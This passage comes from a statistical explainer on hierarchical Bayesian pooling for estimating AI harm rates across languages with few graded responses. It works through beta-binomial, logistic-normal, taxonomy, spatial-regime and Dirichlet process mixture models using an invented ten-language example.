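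The next table keeps the prior mean at 3% and changes only the strength. The last column shows the probability of the ten observed counts relative to their probability at a strength of 14.

| Prior strength | A (8/400) | F (0/50) | H (0/25) | I (5/40) | J (3/20) | Relative probability of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 12.6% | 0.02 |
| 14 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 1 |
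| 50 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 7 |
| 100 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 9 |
| No spread | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3 |

A's estimate hardly changes unless the spread disappears altogether, while J's falls from 12.6% to 5.0%. J ranks above I when the prior's strength is below about 14.3, but the order reverses at higher strengths because I has twice as many responses, so the prior moves its estimate less.

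The last column shows that the data are less probable under a strength of 14 than under 50 or 100, or even under no spread at all. The figure of 14 came from matching the variance in the normal model, where the simple moment estimate depends heavily on the two extreme languages. The beta-binomial probability also reflects how closely A, B and C agree, with rates of 2.0% to 2.5% on 900 responses in total. That agreement is more probable if the true rates lie close together, which favors the higher strengths.

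We can't safely conclude that J's rate is about 5%, because no single beta curve describes eight similar languages and two very different ones well. The fitted strength is a compromise between them. (Mixture priors, discussed later, allow for separate groups.) Reporting only the estimate from the best-fitting strength would hide how much of J's fall from 15% depends on this one assumption.

### Logistic regression with normal random effects

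The beta-binomial model has no simple place for covariates. The standard alternative keeps the binomial counts and puts the linking model on the log-odds scale:

yᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ)

log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = xᵢ′β + vᵢ, with vᵢ ~ N(0, σ²).

Here the random effects are normal but the data are not, so the posterior mean has no simple formula and software calculates it numerically. Malec and Müller start from a model of this type for whether women in different US counties had had a mammogram. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends the same family of models for AI evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 data points per group.

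Binomial models do not automatically account for unequal sampling, as *A Two-Stage Bayesian Small Area Estimation Approach for Proportions* (2023) notes. *A spatial variance-smoothing area level model for small area estimation* (2022) describes one remedy, which is to replace the number of responses with an effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would be equally informative. *Toward a Principled Workflow* combines the two count models, using area effects that are normal on the log-odds scale and a beta-binomial distribution that allows for extra variation between the sampled neighbourhoods within an area. The combined model accepts zero counts without phantom data. In the paper's Kenyan example, it shrank the estimates for the smallest areas more than the Fay–Herriot model did.

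On the log-odds scale, equal steps are roughly equal ratios at low rates, and 0.1% is as far below 2% as 29% is above it. The centre is also now the median rate across slices, no longer the average. If the median is 2% and σ is 1, the average is 3.1%, because the high rates pull it up.

The next table compares the three models. The normal and beta-binomial columns use the earlier settings, and the logistic column uses a median of 2% and σ = 1.

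| Language | Direct estimate | Normal model | Beta-binomial | Logistic-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| F | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| H | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| I | 12.5% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 8.8% |
| J | 15.0% | 10.5% | 10.1% | 8.3% |

The two count models have almost the same average rate, but the logistic model's estimate for F is twice the beta model's. The beta prior, with a strength of 14, is densest near zero and implies that 18% of languages have harm rates below 0.1%. Under the logistic model only about one language in 800 has a rate that low, so a clean record is more likely to be luck. F's data can't show which estimate is better, because 50 clean responses are only 1.4 times as probable at a rate of 0.7% as at 1.4%. For J the logistic estimate is lower, partly because the logistic prior has a smaller standard deviation than the beta prior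 (3.5 percentage points against 4.4).

For a language with no observed harms, the pooled estimate depends largely on what the evaluator assumed about very low rates. Reporting estimates from both models would show this dependence. If a decision depends on whether F's rate is 0.7% or 1.4%, someone will have to grade more responses.

### Priors for the spread between slices

Estimating the spread is harder still when almost every count is zero or one. The beta-binomial model shows why. For a slice with n responses, the expected value of y(y − 1) is

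n(n − 1)(μ² + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the true rates. The left-hand quantity counts ordered pairs of harmful responses within the same slice, and it is zero whenever y is zero or one. Evidence of spread therefore comes from slices with at least two harmful responses.

Languages D to H have three harmful responses in 275, with no two in the same language. Matching moments would give a negative σ², which is set to zero, so all five languages would get the same estimated rate, 1.1%. But chance would produce about one same-language pair if the true rates were equal, and about two if their standard deviation were as large as their mean, so seeing none is weak evidence about whether the rates differ.

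When most counts are zero or one, a Bayesian estimate of σ, the spread between subgroups on the log-odds scale, stays close to its prior, and default priors that look harmless can differ greatly. *Toward a Principled Workflow* uses a prior with only a 1% probability that σ exceeds 1. If that prior is exponential, as this rule usually implies, its median σ is 0.15. With that σ and a median harm rate of 2%, 95% of languages would have rates between 1.5% and 2.7%. The documentation of NIMBLE, a software package for Bayesian models, uses a different prior in an example with 48 trials of the diabetes drug Avandia, many of which recorded no heart attacks in at least one arm. That prior gives a 26% probability that σ exceeds 1 and about a 1 in 2,000 chance that it is below 0.32, compared with 77% under the exponential prior.

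Neither default was designed for harm rates. The Kenyan survey concerned antenatal care, which most women received, and its results were not sensitive to the prior. Bowyer and colleagues use a third default when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage. They give the beta-binomial strength a prior with a mean of 1, which puts the probability of a strength above 14 at less than one in a million. This may be reasonable for accuracy on reading passages that differ greatly in difficulty. Applied to the ten languages, it would almost rule out the strengths that fit best, so there would be little pooling.

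Medical statisticians have tested such choices on rare side effects. In *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events*, Günhan, Röver and Friede (2018) simulated small collections of trials and fitted a binomial model with normal random effects. A weakly informative prior on the treatment effect, which rules out only implausibly large values, reduced bias and shortened the intervals while keeping similar coverage. *On estimands and the analysis of adverse events* (2018) also reports satisfactory results with weakly informative priors on the spread between trials. This is encouraging for harm rates, but those studies estimated the difference between a drug and its comparator across all trials, whereas an evaluator wants the rate in each slice.

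Analysts can guard against a bad prior for σ by converting it into a range of harm rates before they look at the results. If someone who knows the system would find that range absurd, the prior is wrong for the task. If two priors both look reasonable, fitting the model with each shows which slice estimates depend on the choice.

### What a slice with no data can receive

Suppose the system also serves an eleventh language, K, for which nobody has graded any responses. With n and y both zero, the beta-binomial formula gives a/(a + b), the prior mean of 3%. The logistic model gives an average of 3.1%, but with a 95% range of 0.3% to 12.7%. Reporting the range is more honest, since the single figure contains no information specific to K.

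Covariates can narrow it. If an automated judge has scored K's responses, the prediction can use those scores, provided they relate to human grades in K as they do elsewhere. Known groupings also help. In the Kenyan survey, 6 of 300 small areas had no sampled neighbourhood. Giving each of the 47 counties its own baseline allowed predictions for those areas to be based on their counties, whereas a single national baseline made estimates vary too little across the map. But *Toward a Principled Workflow* warns that below some level of data "no model can resuscitate the analysis".

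These predictions all assume that the missing slice resembles the measured ones. That is doubtful for languages, because safety training in a language with no available graders may also have been limited, and the harm rate could be well above the predicted rate.

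## What exchangeability assumes and how known structure replaces it

Pooling can predict a harm rate for the ungraded language K only by treating K as interchangeable with the ten measured languages. This assumption, called exchangeability, means that relabelling the languages before seeing any outcomes would not change the model.

### The definition and de Finetti's theorem

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, define exchangeability for the true effects of a treatment in a set of medical studies. For harm rates, the definition requires that

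p(θ₁, …, θₘ) = p(θ_π(1), …, θ_π(m))

for every reordering π of the m slices. An analyst who accepts this for the invented languages must think it equally probable, before seeing any grades, that H has a rate of 1% and J of 10%, or the reverse. The assumption concerns only the true rates. The direct estimates are not exchangeable, because J's 20 responses give a noisier estimate than A's 400.

Exchangeable rates can still differ widely. Gelman (2022), in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*, recalls that the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected in 1972 to an exchangeable prior for schools because schools differ a great deal. Gelman replies that Kempthorne confused exchangeable with identical. Exchangeability requires only that the analyst has no basis for saying beforehand which schools are better. If the schools turn out to be very different, the model will pool them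 only a little.

A theorem that Bruno de Finetti first proved in 1929 for yes-or-no outcomes explains why exchangeability leads to pooling. If the list of slices could go on indefinitely and remain exchangeable, the rates behave as if someone first picked a distribution G at random and then drew every rate independently from it. Because G is unknown, we can use each slice's data to learn about G and, through it, about the other slices.

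*Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) notes that the theorem can fail for an exchangeable list that could not be part of a longer exchangeable list. For example, the ten languages' shares of all harmful responses could be exchangeable, but they must add up to 100%, so a high share for one language lowers the others. Independent draws from an unknown G cannot produce that negative relationship. Harm rates do not have to add up to a fixed total, and the theorem does not require infinite data. Orbanz and Roy (2013), in *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures*, explain that exchangeability is an assumption that the data source would produce exchangeable samples of any size.

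### Exchangeability does not imply a normal curve or a single group

De Finetti's theorem shows that some G exists but does not give its shape. *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996) derives a normal distribution for group averages only by also assuming that their mean and standard deviation capture everything relevant about them. Higgins and colleagues also treat the shape as a separate judgement.

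Adding slices makes the shape of G clearer, but it gives no more reason to assume that G is normal. The central limit theorem applies to averages of many independent quantities, and the true rates of different slices are not such averages. *Heterogeneity estimation in meta-analysis of standardized mean differences* makes this point and cites a review of 54 meta-analyses of psychological treatments. The skewness of their effect estimates had a median of 0.52 and ranged from −2 to 3.67, whereas a normal distribution has zero skewness. Some of that skewness is probably noise, since the review used estimated effects.

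Exchangeable slices can also come from more than one group. Suppose each language has an 80% chance of a 2% harm rate and a 20% chance of a 12% rate, independently of the others. This prior describes two different groups, but it is exchangeable because every language has the same chance of belonging to either. The grades then distinguish languages that were interchangeable beforehand, giving J a 90% probability of being in the high group and H a 2% probability.

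### What a Dirichlet process mixture keeps and what it drops

The Fay–Herriot model assumes that G is normal, so only its centre and spread have to be estimated. A Dirichlet process mixture treats the whole distribution G as unknown, but still treats the items as exchangeable apart from their covariates. Green (2010), in *Colouring and breaking sticks*, presents it as a natural extension of the standard model. *Do Finetti* (2024), a paper on causal inference, also lists Dirichlet processes among its examples of exchangeable sequences.

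This prior groups slices into clusters, and the next section explains how. If we knew the clusters, we could swap only slices in the same cluster without changing the model. But we don't know the clusters beforehand, and the prior treats every slice alike, so the slices are exchangeable until we see the data.

Malec and Müller still treat county effects as exchangeable, although their wording could suggest otherwise. They say that older methods rely on "parametric exchangeability assumptions", which may be wrong, and they propose a model in which a county borrows from only some of the other counties. This model drops the parametric assumption about county effects, but the effects still come from one common distribution, which has an unknown shape and doesn't refer to any particular county. The model departs from exchangeability elsewhere, through county covariates and a separate normal effect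 for each of 198 sampling strata, which group socio-economically similar places.

In an AI evaluation, a Dirichlet process mixture might show that languages I and J behave alike, but it could not use the fact that the AI model was trained on very little text in either, even if analysts knew this. Analysts have to include such facts explicitly in the linking model.

### Exchangeability given covariates

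An analyst who knows something relevant about the slices can no longer reasonably assume that their rates are exchangeable, but may be able to assume that what remains after accounting for that knowledge is. Higgins and his co-authors call this partial exchangeability. In the Fay–Herriot linking model, θᵢ = xᵢ′β + vᵢ, the random effects vᵢ are exchangeable while the rates θᵢ are not, because each slice has its own prediction xᵢ′β. *The role of exchangeability in causal inference* (2020) explains that de Finetti's original version used categories, with units comparable within each category but not across them.

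Leaving out a known covariate is also a modelling decision. In a comment under Gelman's post, one reader argues that exchangeability is a choice about which information to use, since anything looks exchangeable to someone who knows nothing about it. According to another comment, omitting an available covariate amounts to setting its coefficient to exactly zero, which is almost never right.

The amount of training text is one candidate covariate for languages. Suppose that languages with little text have a predicted harm rate of 8%, and that the covariate reduces the between-slice variance from 0.002 to 0.0005. If J has little text, its pooled estimate is 10.1%, close to the earlier 10.5%, but the weight on its own data falls from 0.63 to 0.30. If H also has little text, its estimate rises from 1.0% to 5.2%, although all 25 of its responses were harmless. The higher estimate could be correct,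 because a language with a true rate of 8% would produce 25 harmless responses out of 25 about one time in eight. But its accuracy now depends mostly on whether training text predicts harm in H as it does in other languages.

It would be hard to check with ten slices. Malec and Müller chose two covariates from 22 candidates using data from 3,060 counties. With the ten languages, any estimated coefficient would depend heavily on I and J, and at least one of 22 candidates might well separate those two from the rest by chance. Evaluators with few slices would do better to choose one or two covariates before they see the grades. Good covariates can be worth the effort. On an AI benchmark, Kawano and colleagues found that covariates generally contributed more than any other part of the model.

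Covariates correct only some of the differences between slices. *Externally Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Izem and colleagues, 2026), a review of clinical trials that borrow patients from outside sources, distinguishes "covariate shift", a difference in measured characteristics, from "outcome drift", a difference in outcomes between patients with the same characteristics. In an AI evaluation, covariate shift would occur if one language's prompts included more medical questions than another's. Outcome drift would occur if the model gave harmful answers more often in one language than in another to the same questions. A covariate for topic can correct the shift, but the drift stays in the random effect and can be detected only with graded responses from that language.

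### Nested effects along a taxonomy

Slices often belong to known categories, such as languages within language families or task types within benchmarks. Kawano and colleagues add one random effect for each level of such a taxonomy. With two levels, the linking model is

θᵢ = xᵢ′β + u_g(i) + vᵢ, with u_g ~ N(0, σ_u²) and vᵢ ~ N(0, σ_v²),

where g(i) is the family that contains language i. All languages in a family share the effect u, while v belongs to one language. The variance σ_u² absorbs differences between families that the covariates do not explain, and σ_v² absorbs the remaining differences between languages within a family. Two languages in the same family then have a correlation of σ_u²/(σ_u² + σ_v²) in their departures from the covariate prediction, and languages in different families have a correlation of zero. Languages are still exchangeable within a family, and so are the families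 themselves.

If the centre stays at 3% and the earlier variance of 0.002 is split into 0.0015 between language families and 0.0005 within them, the estimate for J now depends on which other languages are in its family.

| J's family | Family's predicted rate | J's pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| I and J | 10.3% | 11.7% |
| A and J | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| No families in the model | (3% for all) | 10.5% |

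Language I's high harm rate suggests that J's high rate is real, while A's 400 mostly harmless responses suggest that it is partly due to chance. If the ungraded language K belonged to the same family as I and J, its estimate would be 10.3% instead of 3%.

The data determine how much each level matters. If the families hardly differ beyond what their covariates explain, σ_u² will be close to zero and the model will reduce to the ordinary one. But σ_u² may have to be estimated from only four or five families, so its estimate is even less reliable than that of σ². Kawano and colleagues therefore replace the flat prior of their basic model with weakly informative priors on the variances. A taxonomy can also be irrelevant to the outcome. For example, related languages may share grammar and vocabulary even though the model did not receive similar safety training in them.

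### Neighbours, similarity and regimes

Some structure has no clear categories. Two counties ten miles apart are more alike than two counties a thousand miles apart, even if no boundary separates them. *Local Exchangeability* (2019) formalises this idea by allowing a swap between units with nearby covariates to change the distribution by a limited amount. A simple linking model of this kind lets the covariance between two random effects decline with the distance δ between slices:

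Cov(vᵢ, vⱼ) = σ² exp(−δᵢⱼ/ℓ),

where ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades. Survey statisticians usually measure distance on a map or link areas that share a border. For languages, an evaluator would need some other measure, such as shared vocabulary, and a poor choice would make the model borrow from the wrong slices.

Smooth models of this sort blur sharp boundaries. Maranzano, Mattera and Sugasawa (2026), in *Small Area Estimation Under Spatial Regimes*, developed an alternative for farm output in northern Italy's Po Valley, where flat land and mountains support different kinds of farming. Their spatially clustered Fay–Herriot model divides the map into K regimes, each with its own coefficients and between-area variance. It looks for the division that maximises

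log-likelihood + φ × (number of neighbouring pairs in the same regime).

The algorithm alternates between fitting a Fay–Herriot model within each regime and moving areas, one at a time, to the regime that gives the highest score. When φ is zero, the map has no influence. Higher values favour regimes that form connected regions, but an area can still differ from its neighbours if its data are distinctive enough.

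The evidence comes from simulations on the valley's real map of 256 areas, with three true regimes. When altitude defined the regimes and the covariate predicted the outcome well, a moderate penalty (φ = 0.5) reduced the typical error by about 12% compared with a single Fay–Herriot model. When the covariate was a weak predictor, the same penalty reduced it by only 5%, and a penalty of 1 made the estimates slightly worse than the single model's. When the coefficients varied smoothly across the map instead of changing at boundaries, the method barely improved the estimates.

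These reductions assume that the analyst knows there are three regimes. At φ = 0.5, a standard selection criterion selected three regimes in only 9% to 45% of the simulated datasets, depending on the design. The method also needs many slices, because ten languages in three regimes would leave about three languages to estimate each regime's intercept, slope and variance.

### Borrowing between unlike states

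The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests students across the United States, does not publish a subgroup's average score if the sample has fewer than 62 students from that subgroup, so the results of many minority groups go unreported. In *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, Yavuz and Kaplan (2026) tested a way to estimate these averages when the borrowed data come from unlike places. In clinical trials, "dynamic borrowing" means relying more on old data when they agree with the new. Yavuz and Kaplan's version lets every regression coefficient differ between states and gives each coefficient its own between-state variance. They compared it with the standard model, which has a random effect for each state but the same coefficients everywhere.

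They built an artificial student population that matched published results for eighth-grade mathematics, so they knew every true average. They then selected the ten states most similar to the national pattern and the ten least similar, and drew 100 samples from each set. They estimated averages for racial and ethnic groups within states when the group fell below the 62-student threshold. Errors are in test points, on a scale with a standard deviation of 40.

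| States | Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Root-mean-square error, all groups | Same, groups averaging 3 students or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Standard | 72% | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| Similar | Dynamic borrowing | 93% | 13.6 | 24.5 |
| Dissimilar | Standard | 50% | 8.4 | 9.9 |
| Dissimilar | Dynamic borrowing | 93% | 13.5 | 28.1 |

The standard model failed in the dissimilar states because it borrowed too much. Alaska's samples had about 26 Asian students on average, and the model pulled their estimated average too far towards the national pattern. Its intervals contained the true value only 2% of the time, and its typical error was 19 points. With dynamic borrowing, the intervals contained the true value 95% of the time, and the typical error was 8 points.

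The ranking by error reversed in the smallest groups. Samples from Nebraska had about two Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander students each, and dynamic borrowing raised the typical error from 12 to 37 points. Yavuz and Kaplan attribute such errors to differences between the borrowed source and the target group. Their results make this doubtful as the main cause, because in groups of three or fewer the error was nearly as large in the similar states as in the dissimilar ones. A simple average of two students' scores would have a standard error of about 28 points, so the method probably borrowed very little for these groups. The standard model also had an advantage in the smallest groups because their true averages in the artificial population were close to the national ones.

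They also applied both models to real scores from 78 countries in the international PISA tests, grouped by students' immigration status. The gap between native and first-generation immigrant students ranged from 96 points in the immigrants' favour to 91 points against them, so a model with one gap for all countries could not fit the data well. For groups of 30 students or fewer, that model's intervals were about 6 points wide, compared with 109 for the direct estimates and 79 for dynamic borrowing. An ordinary hierarchical model that let the coefficients vary by country performed almost identically to dynamic borrowing. The improvement therefore came from letting the immigration gap vary, and dynamic borrowing's special prior added little with so many countries.

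Yavuz and Kaplan describe their countries as exchangeable in the effect of family background, which varied little, but not in the effect of immigration, which varied a lot. Under the formal definition, their model treats the countries as exchangeable in both, because the country coefficients for each effect come from a common distribution, with a larger variance for immigration. To treat the countries as non-exchangeable, the model would need information about them, such as whether their immigration policies favour skilled workers.

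## How a Dirichlet process mixture decides which slices to pool

Covariates and taxonomies improve pooling only when someone knows the relevant structure beforehand. Often nobody does, and the normal linking model then treats every slice's departure as a draw from one normal distribution, so a few extreme slices can determine how much it pools all the others. A Dirichlet process mixture reduces this problem by grouping the slices while it estimates their rates.

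### Two extreme languages set the spread for all ten

In the ten-language example, languages I and J account for 90% of the total squared distance from the 3% centre. As shown earlier, the estimated between-slice variance is zero without them. Including them raises it to about 0.002, which gives the other eight languages weights between 0.68 and 0.97 on their own noisy rates.

Suppose the eight ordinary languages, including H, all have a true harm rate of 1.9%. With a weight of 0.68 on H's 25 responses, its pooled estimate would have a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for the combined rate of the eight languages. H's estimate is much less precise than it could be because two other languages, I and J, are unusual. The model also pulls I and J towards 3%, a rate that neither is likely to have.

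*A two-component normal mixture alternative to the Fay-Herriot model* (Chakraborty, Datta and Mandal, 2018) describes this as a general weakness of the Fay–Herriot model. One extreme enough area can inflate the estimated variance until every pooled estimate reverts to its direct estimate.

### Two groups with fixed rates

The simplest remedy is a prior with two groups, like the one in the discussion of exchangeability. Suppose we knew that the harm rate is 2% in the low group and 13% in the high group, which contains 20% of languages. (The combined rate is 1.9% for languages A to H and 13.3% for I and J.) For a language with y harmful responses out of n, Bayes' rule gives the odds of being in the high group as

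(0.2/0.8) × (0.13/0.02)ʸ × (0.87/0.98)ⁿ⁻ʸ.

Each harmful response multiplies the odds by 6.5, and each harmless one divides them by 1.13. For J, with 3 harmful responses in 20, the odds are about 9 to 1 in favor of the 13% rate over the 2% rate, a probability of 0.90. Its estimated rate is then 0.90 × 13% + 0.10 × 2% = 11.9%.

| Slice | Harmful / graded | Probability of the high group | Two-group estimate | One normal curve |
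|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8/400 | 0.00 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| G | 1/40 | 0.02 | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| H | 0/25 | 0.01 | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| I | 5/40 | 0.98 | 12.8% | 10.3% |
| J | 3/20 | 0.90 | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| A new slice | 1/5 | 0.50 | 7.5% | 8.1% |

H now pools almost completely with the ordinary languages, while the estimates for I and J stay high. The amount of pooling now depends on a slice's own result as well as its sample size.

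The new slice, with one harmful response in five, is equally likely to belong to the high group or the low group. Its estimate of 7.5% is the average of the two groups' rates, and no slice in this model has a true rate of 7.5%, so reporting the even odds would tell a reader more than reporting the average. One more harmful response would raise the probability that the slice belongs to the high group to 87%, while five more harmless ones would lower it only to 36%.

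In practice, though, nobody knows the two rates or the number of groups in advance. Fixing them would also give a language with 20 harmful responses in 40 an estimate of only 13%.

### Leaving the number of groups open

A Dirichlet process mixture estimates the groups' positions and sizes from the data and puts no fixed limit on their number. With harm counts, the model is

yᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ)

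log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = xᵢ′β + vᵢ

vᵢ ~ N(μᵢ, τᵢ²)

(μᵢ, τᵢ²) ~ G, with G ~ DP(α, G₀).

The top two lines are the logistic model described earlier, except that each slice's random effect now has its own mean and variance, drawn from an unknown distribution G. G is an infinite list of mean–variance pairs, each with a weight. Because G is discrete, several slices can draw the same pair, and those slices form a cluster. Each pair defines a normal distribution, called a component, from which the slices in that cluster draw their random effects, so their harm rates can still differ somewhat. If one component has nearly all the weight, the model reduces to the earlier one.

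The prior on G has two ingredients. The base distribution G₀ supplies the pairs, and the concentration parameter α controls how the weight spreads over them. Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, sets out the usual construction, known as stick-breaking. Start with a stick of length 1 and break off a random fraction b₁, which becomes the weight of one component. Then break a random fraction b₂ off what is left, and continue without end:

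w₁ = b₁, w₂ = b₂(1 − b₁), w₃ = b₃(1 − b₂)(1 − b₁), …

Each fraction comes from a Beta(1, α) distribution, whose mean is 1/(1 + α). With α = 1, each break takes half of the remaining stick on average, leaving about 3% after five breaks. With α = 5, each break takes a sixth on average, leaving about 40%. As α increases, the weight therefore shifts from a few dominant components to many small ones.

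We can also describe the prior on clusters without mentioning G. Place the slices one at a time. When i − 1 slices already have clusters, slice i

- joins an existing cluster of size s with probability s/(α + i − 1), or
- starts a new cluster with probability α/(α + i − 1).

Suppose α = 1 and the first nine slices form clusters of seven and two. The tenth slice joins the larger cluster with probability 0.7, joins the smaller with probability 0.2, and starts its own with probability 0.1. A slice is more likely to join a larger cluster, but it can always start a new one. The order in which slices are placed does not affect the probability of the final grouping, so the slices are exchangeable.

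The expected number of clusters is the sum of each slice's probability of starting a new cluster. For ten slices and α = 1, this is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9.

### How the counts change the grouping

The rule above applies before we see the grades. To keep the arithmetic simple when we add the grades, we assume for now that all languages in a cluster have exactly the same harm rate. We draw each cluster's rate from a beta distribution with a mean of 5% (a = 1 and b = 19) and keep α = 1.

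The prior probability that all ten languages form one cluster is 1/10. The prior probability that A to H form one cluster and I and J form another is 1/720, so the single cluster is 72 times as probable before we see the data. But the observed counts are about 700 times as probable under the split, which makes the split about ten times as probable as the single cluster afterward.

The same calculation gives much weaker evidence that I and J belong together. One shared cluster is only 2.5 times as probable as two separate clusters.

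Ten slices can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and the number grows rapidly as slices are added. Software therefore explores the groupings by Gibbs sampling, which updates one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. Suppose the sampler has reached J, and the other nine languages currently form two clusters, one containing A to H and the other only I. The sampler removes J from its old cluster and has three options for where to place it.

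| Option for J | Probability before J's data | Probability of 3 harmful in 20 | Probability after J's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join A to H | 80% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Join I | 10% | 16.6% | 59% |
| Start a new cluster | 10% | 6.6% | 23% |

The final column is the product of the two before it, rescaled to add up to 100%. The sampler picks one option at random with these probabilities. J's expected harm rate is 2.1% if it joins A to H, 11.3% if it joins I and 10.0% if it stands alone. The average of these rates, weighted by the probabilities, is 9.3%.

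If J joins I and the sampler then moves to H, H's 25 harmless responses give it an 88% chance of joining the other seven ordinary languages, a 3% chance of joining I and J, and a 9% chance of starting a new cluster. H's average rate is then 2.2%.

J's grouping also depends on α. The probability that J starts a new cluster rises from 23% to 60% with α = 5 and falls to 3% with α = 0.1.

The full model restores the normal curve within each cluster, which requires more steps. Apart from some extra terms for sampling strata, Malec and Müller use this cycle:

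1. Draw the regression coefficients β, given the counts and the current random effects.
2. Draw each slice's random effect, given its own count and its cluster's normal curve.
3. Reassign each slice to an existing or new cluster, as in the example for J but using its current random effect in place of its count.
4. Draw a new mean and variance for each cluster, given the random effects of its members.
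5. Draw new values for α and for the settings of the base distribution.

Reassigning a slice requires the probability of its data under a new cluster, averaged over the base distribution. This average has no formula for some base distributions. *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models* (Neal, 2000) handles these cases with auxiliary parameters, which are a few temporary candidate components to which the slice can be assigned.

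The software repeats the cycle thousands of times and discards the early rounds. A slice's pooled estimate is its average harm rate over the remaining rounds, so it doesn't depend on a single grouping. J's estimate combines rounds in which J shares a cluster with I, is alone, or belongs with the ordinary languages.

The sequential rule also applies to slices with no data. If A to H form one cluster and I and J another, the ungraded language K has a 73% chance of joining the larger cluster, an 18% chance of joining I and J, and a 9% chance of forming a new cluster. Its average harm rate in the simplified model is 3.9%. The 18% is more useful than this average because it is the chance that K is as dangerous as I and J.

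### Choosing the concentration parameter

Because α affects the grouping, most analysts give it a prior and let the data update it. A common default is Gamma(1, 1), which has a mean of 1. *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (Lee, 2026) shows that this default is less neutral than it looks. For 100 units, it implies about 4.8 clusters on average and a 59% chance that a randomly chosen unit belongs to a component with more than half the total weight.

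The second figure follows from the stick-breaking weights. For a fixed α, the chance that a random slice belongs to a majority component is (1/2)^α. Averaging over a Gamma(a, b) prior gives

(b/(b + log 2))ᵃ,

which is 1/1.69 = 0.59 when a and b are both 1. This probability is the same for any number of slices, but the expected number of clusters grows from about 4 for 50 units to about 8 for 2,000.

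One parameter therefore controls both the number of clusters and how unequal the components are. An evaluator who expects two clusters among ten languages needs an α of about 0.43, which implies a 74% chance that a random language belongs to a majority component. Expecting five clusters needs an α of about 3.3, and that probability falls to 10%. The evaluator can't use this prior to specify two clusters that are reliably similar in size.

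Lee proposes starting from a judgment about the number of clusters and then checking what it implies about their weights. In one example, an analyst expects about five clusters among 50 units, with moderate uncertainty. The matching gamma prior gives a unit a 50% chance of belonging to a component with more than half the total weight. If the analyst considers anything above 40% too high, Lee's compromise prior lowers the chance to 40% but raises the expected number of clusters to 5.9. The 40% limit is only an illustration. For harm rates, evaluators may expect a dominant component, with most slices behaving alike and a few standing out.

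The data often do little to correct a poor choice of α. Kyung, Gill and Casella (2010), in *Estimation in Dirichlet Random Effects Models*, found that the data contain little information about α because it affects the likelihood only through the cluster sizes. Its maximum likelihood estimate can even be zero or infinite, so they recommend adding a gamma prior, which keeps the estimate between those extremes.

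Lee's simulations show that the prior can strongly influence the estimated number of clusters. In the noisiest designs, real differences made up only about a fifth of the variation between 100 direct estimates. With the Gamma(1, 1) prior, the estimated number of clusters averaged about 1.5, whether the data came from 5, 10 or 30 components. In a related test with 10 true components, raising the prior expected number of clusters from 5 to 20 raised the estimate from 1.5 to 15.

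### Why clusters are not types of slice

If the software sorts ten languages into three clusters, that is weak evidence that there are three kinds of language, each with something in common.

In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, Miller and Harrison (2013) studied Dirichlet process mixtures with fixed α on data from a finite number of components. They proved that the posterior probability of the correct number of clusters does not approach 1, however much data arrive. Their theorem covers many kinds of data, including normal measurements and binomial counts. Biologists were already using Dirichlet process mixtures to count components, for example distinct populations of impala in genetic samples. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (2013), Miller and Harrison showed that for data from a single normal distribution, the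 posterior probability of exactly one cluster goes to zero as the data grow.

This results from the prior on groupings. With m slices and α = 1, the prior probability that all the slices form one cluster is 1/m. The probability that exactly one slice stands alone while the others stay together is 1/(m − 1), summed over all m choices of that slice. For ten slices these figures are 10% and 11%, and for a thousand slices they are still almost equal. Moving a single slice into its own cluster usually makes the data only a little less probable, so the posterior still gives some probability to small extra clusters.

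Later work partly solves the problem. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that a suitable prior on α can lead to the correct number of clusters. However, its main result requires components that never overlap, and harm rates from 25 responses overlap a great deal. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the negative result to a wider family of models. It also discusses merging the small clusters afterwards or putting a prior directly on a finite number of components.

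For data from K true components, Ascolani's 2026 paper proves that the number of clusters keeps growing with the logarithm of the sample size, but the share of units outside the K largest clusters shrinks towards zero. This is reassuring for a survey with thousands of areas. With only ten languages, each language is a tenth of the sample, and we can't use a result about very large samples to judge whether a language's separate cluster is real.

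Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, used simulations to check how much this inconsistency matters in samples of realistic size. Dirichlet process mixtures overestimated the number of clusters only to a limited degree when the components had the assumed shape. When the assumed shape was wrong, the error could be considerable, even for models with a prior on a finite number of components. For example, it may take two or three normal curves to describe a single skewed group of harm rates.

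Kyung and colleagues call the groups "subclusters" for a similar reason, since the model imposes little penalty for splitting a real group into several pieces. A better summary is the share of sampling rounds in which two slices fall in the same cluster. This share doesn't depend on how the software numbers the clusters or on how many clusters each round has. For I and J, it would show directly how uncertain their connection is. Even a high share would mean only that their harm rates are similar, and the causes could be quite different.

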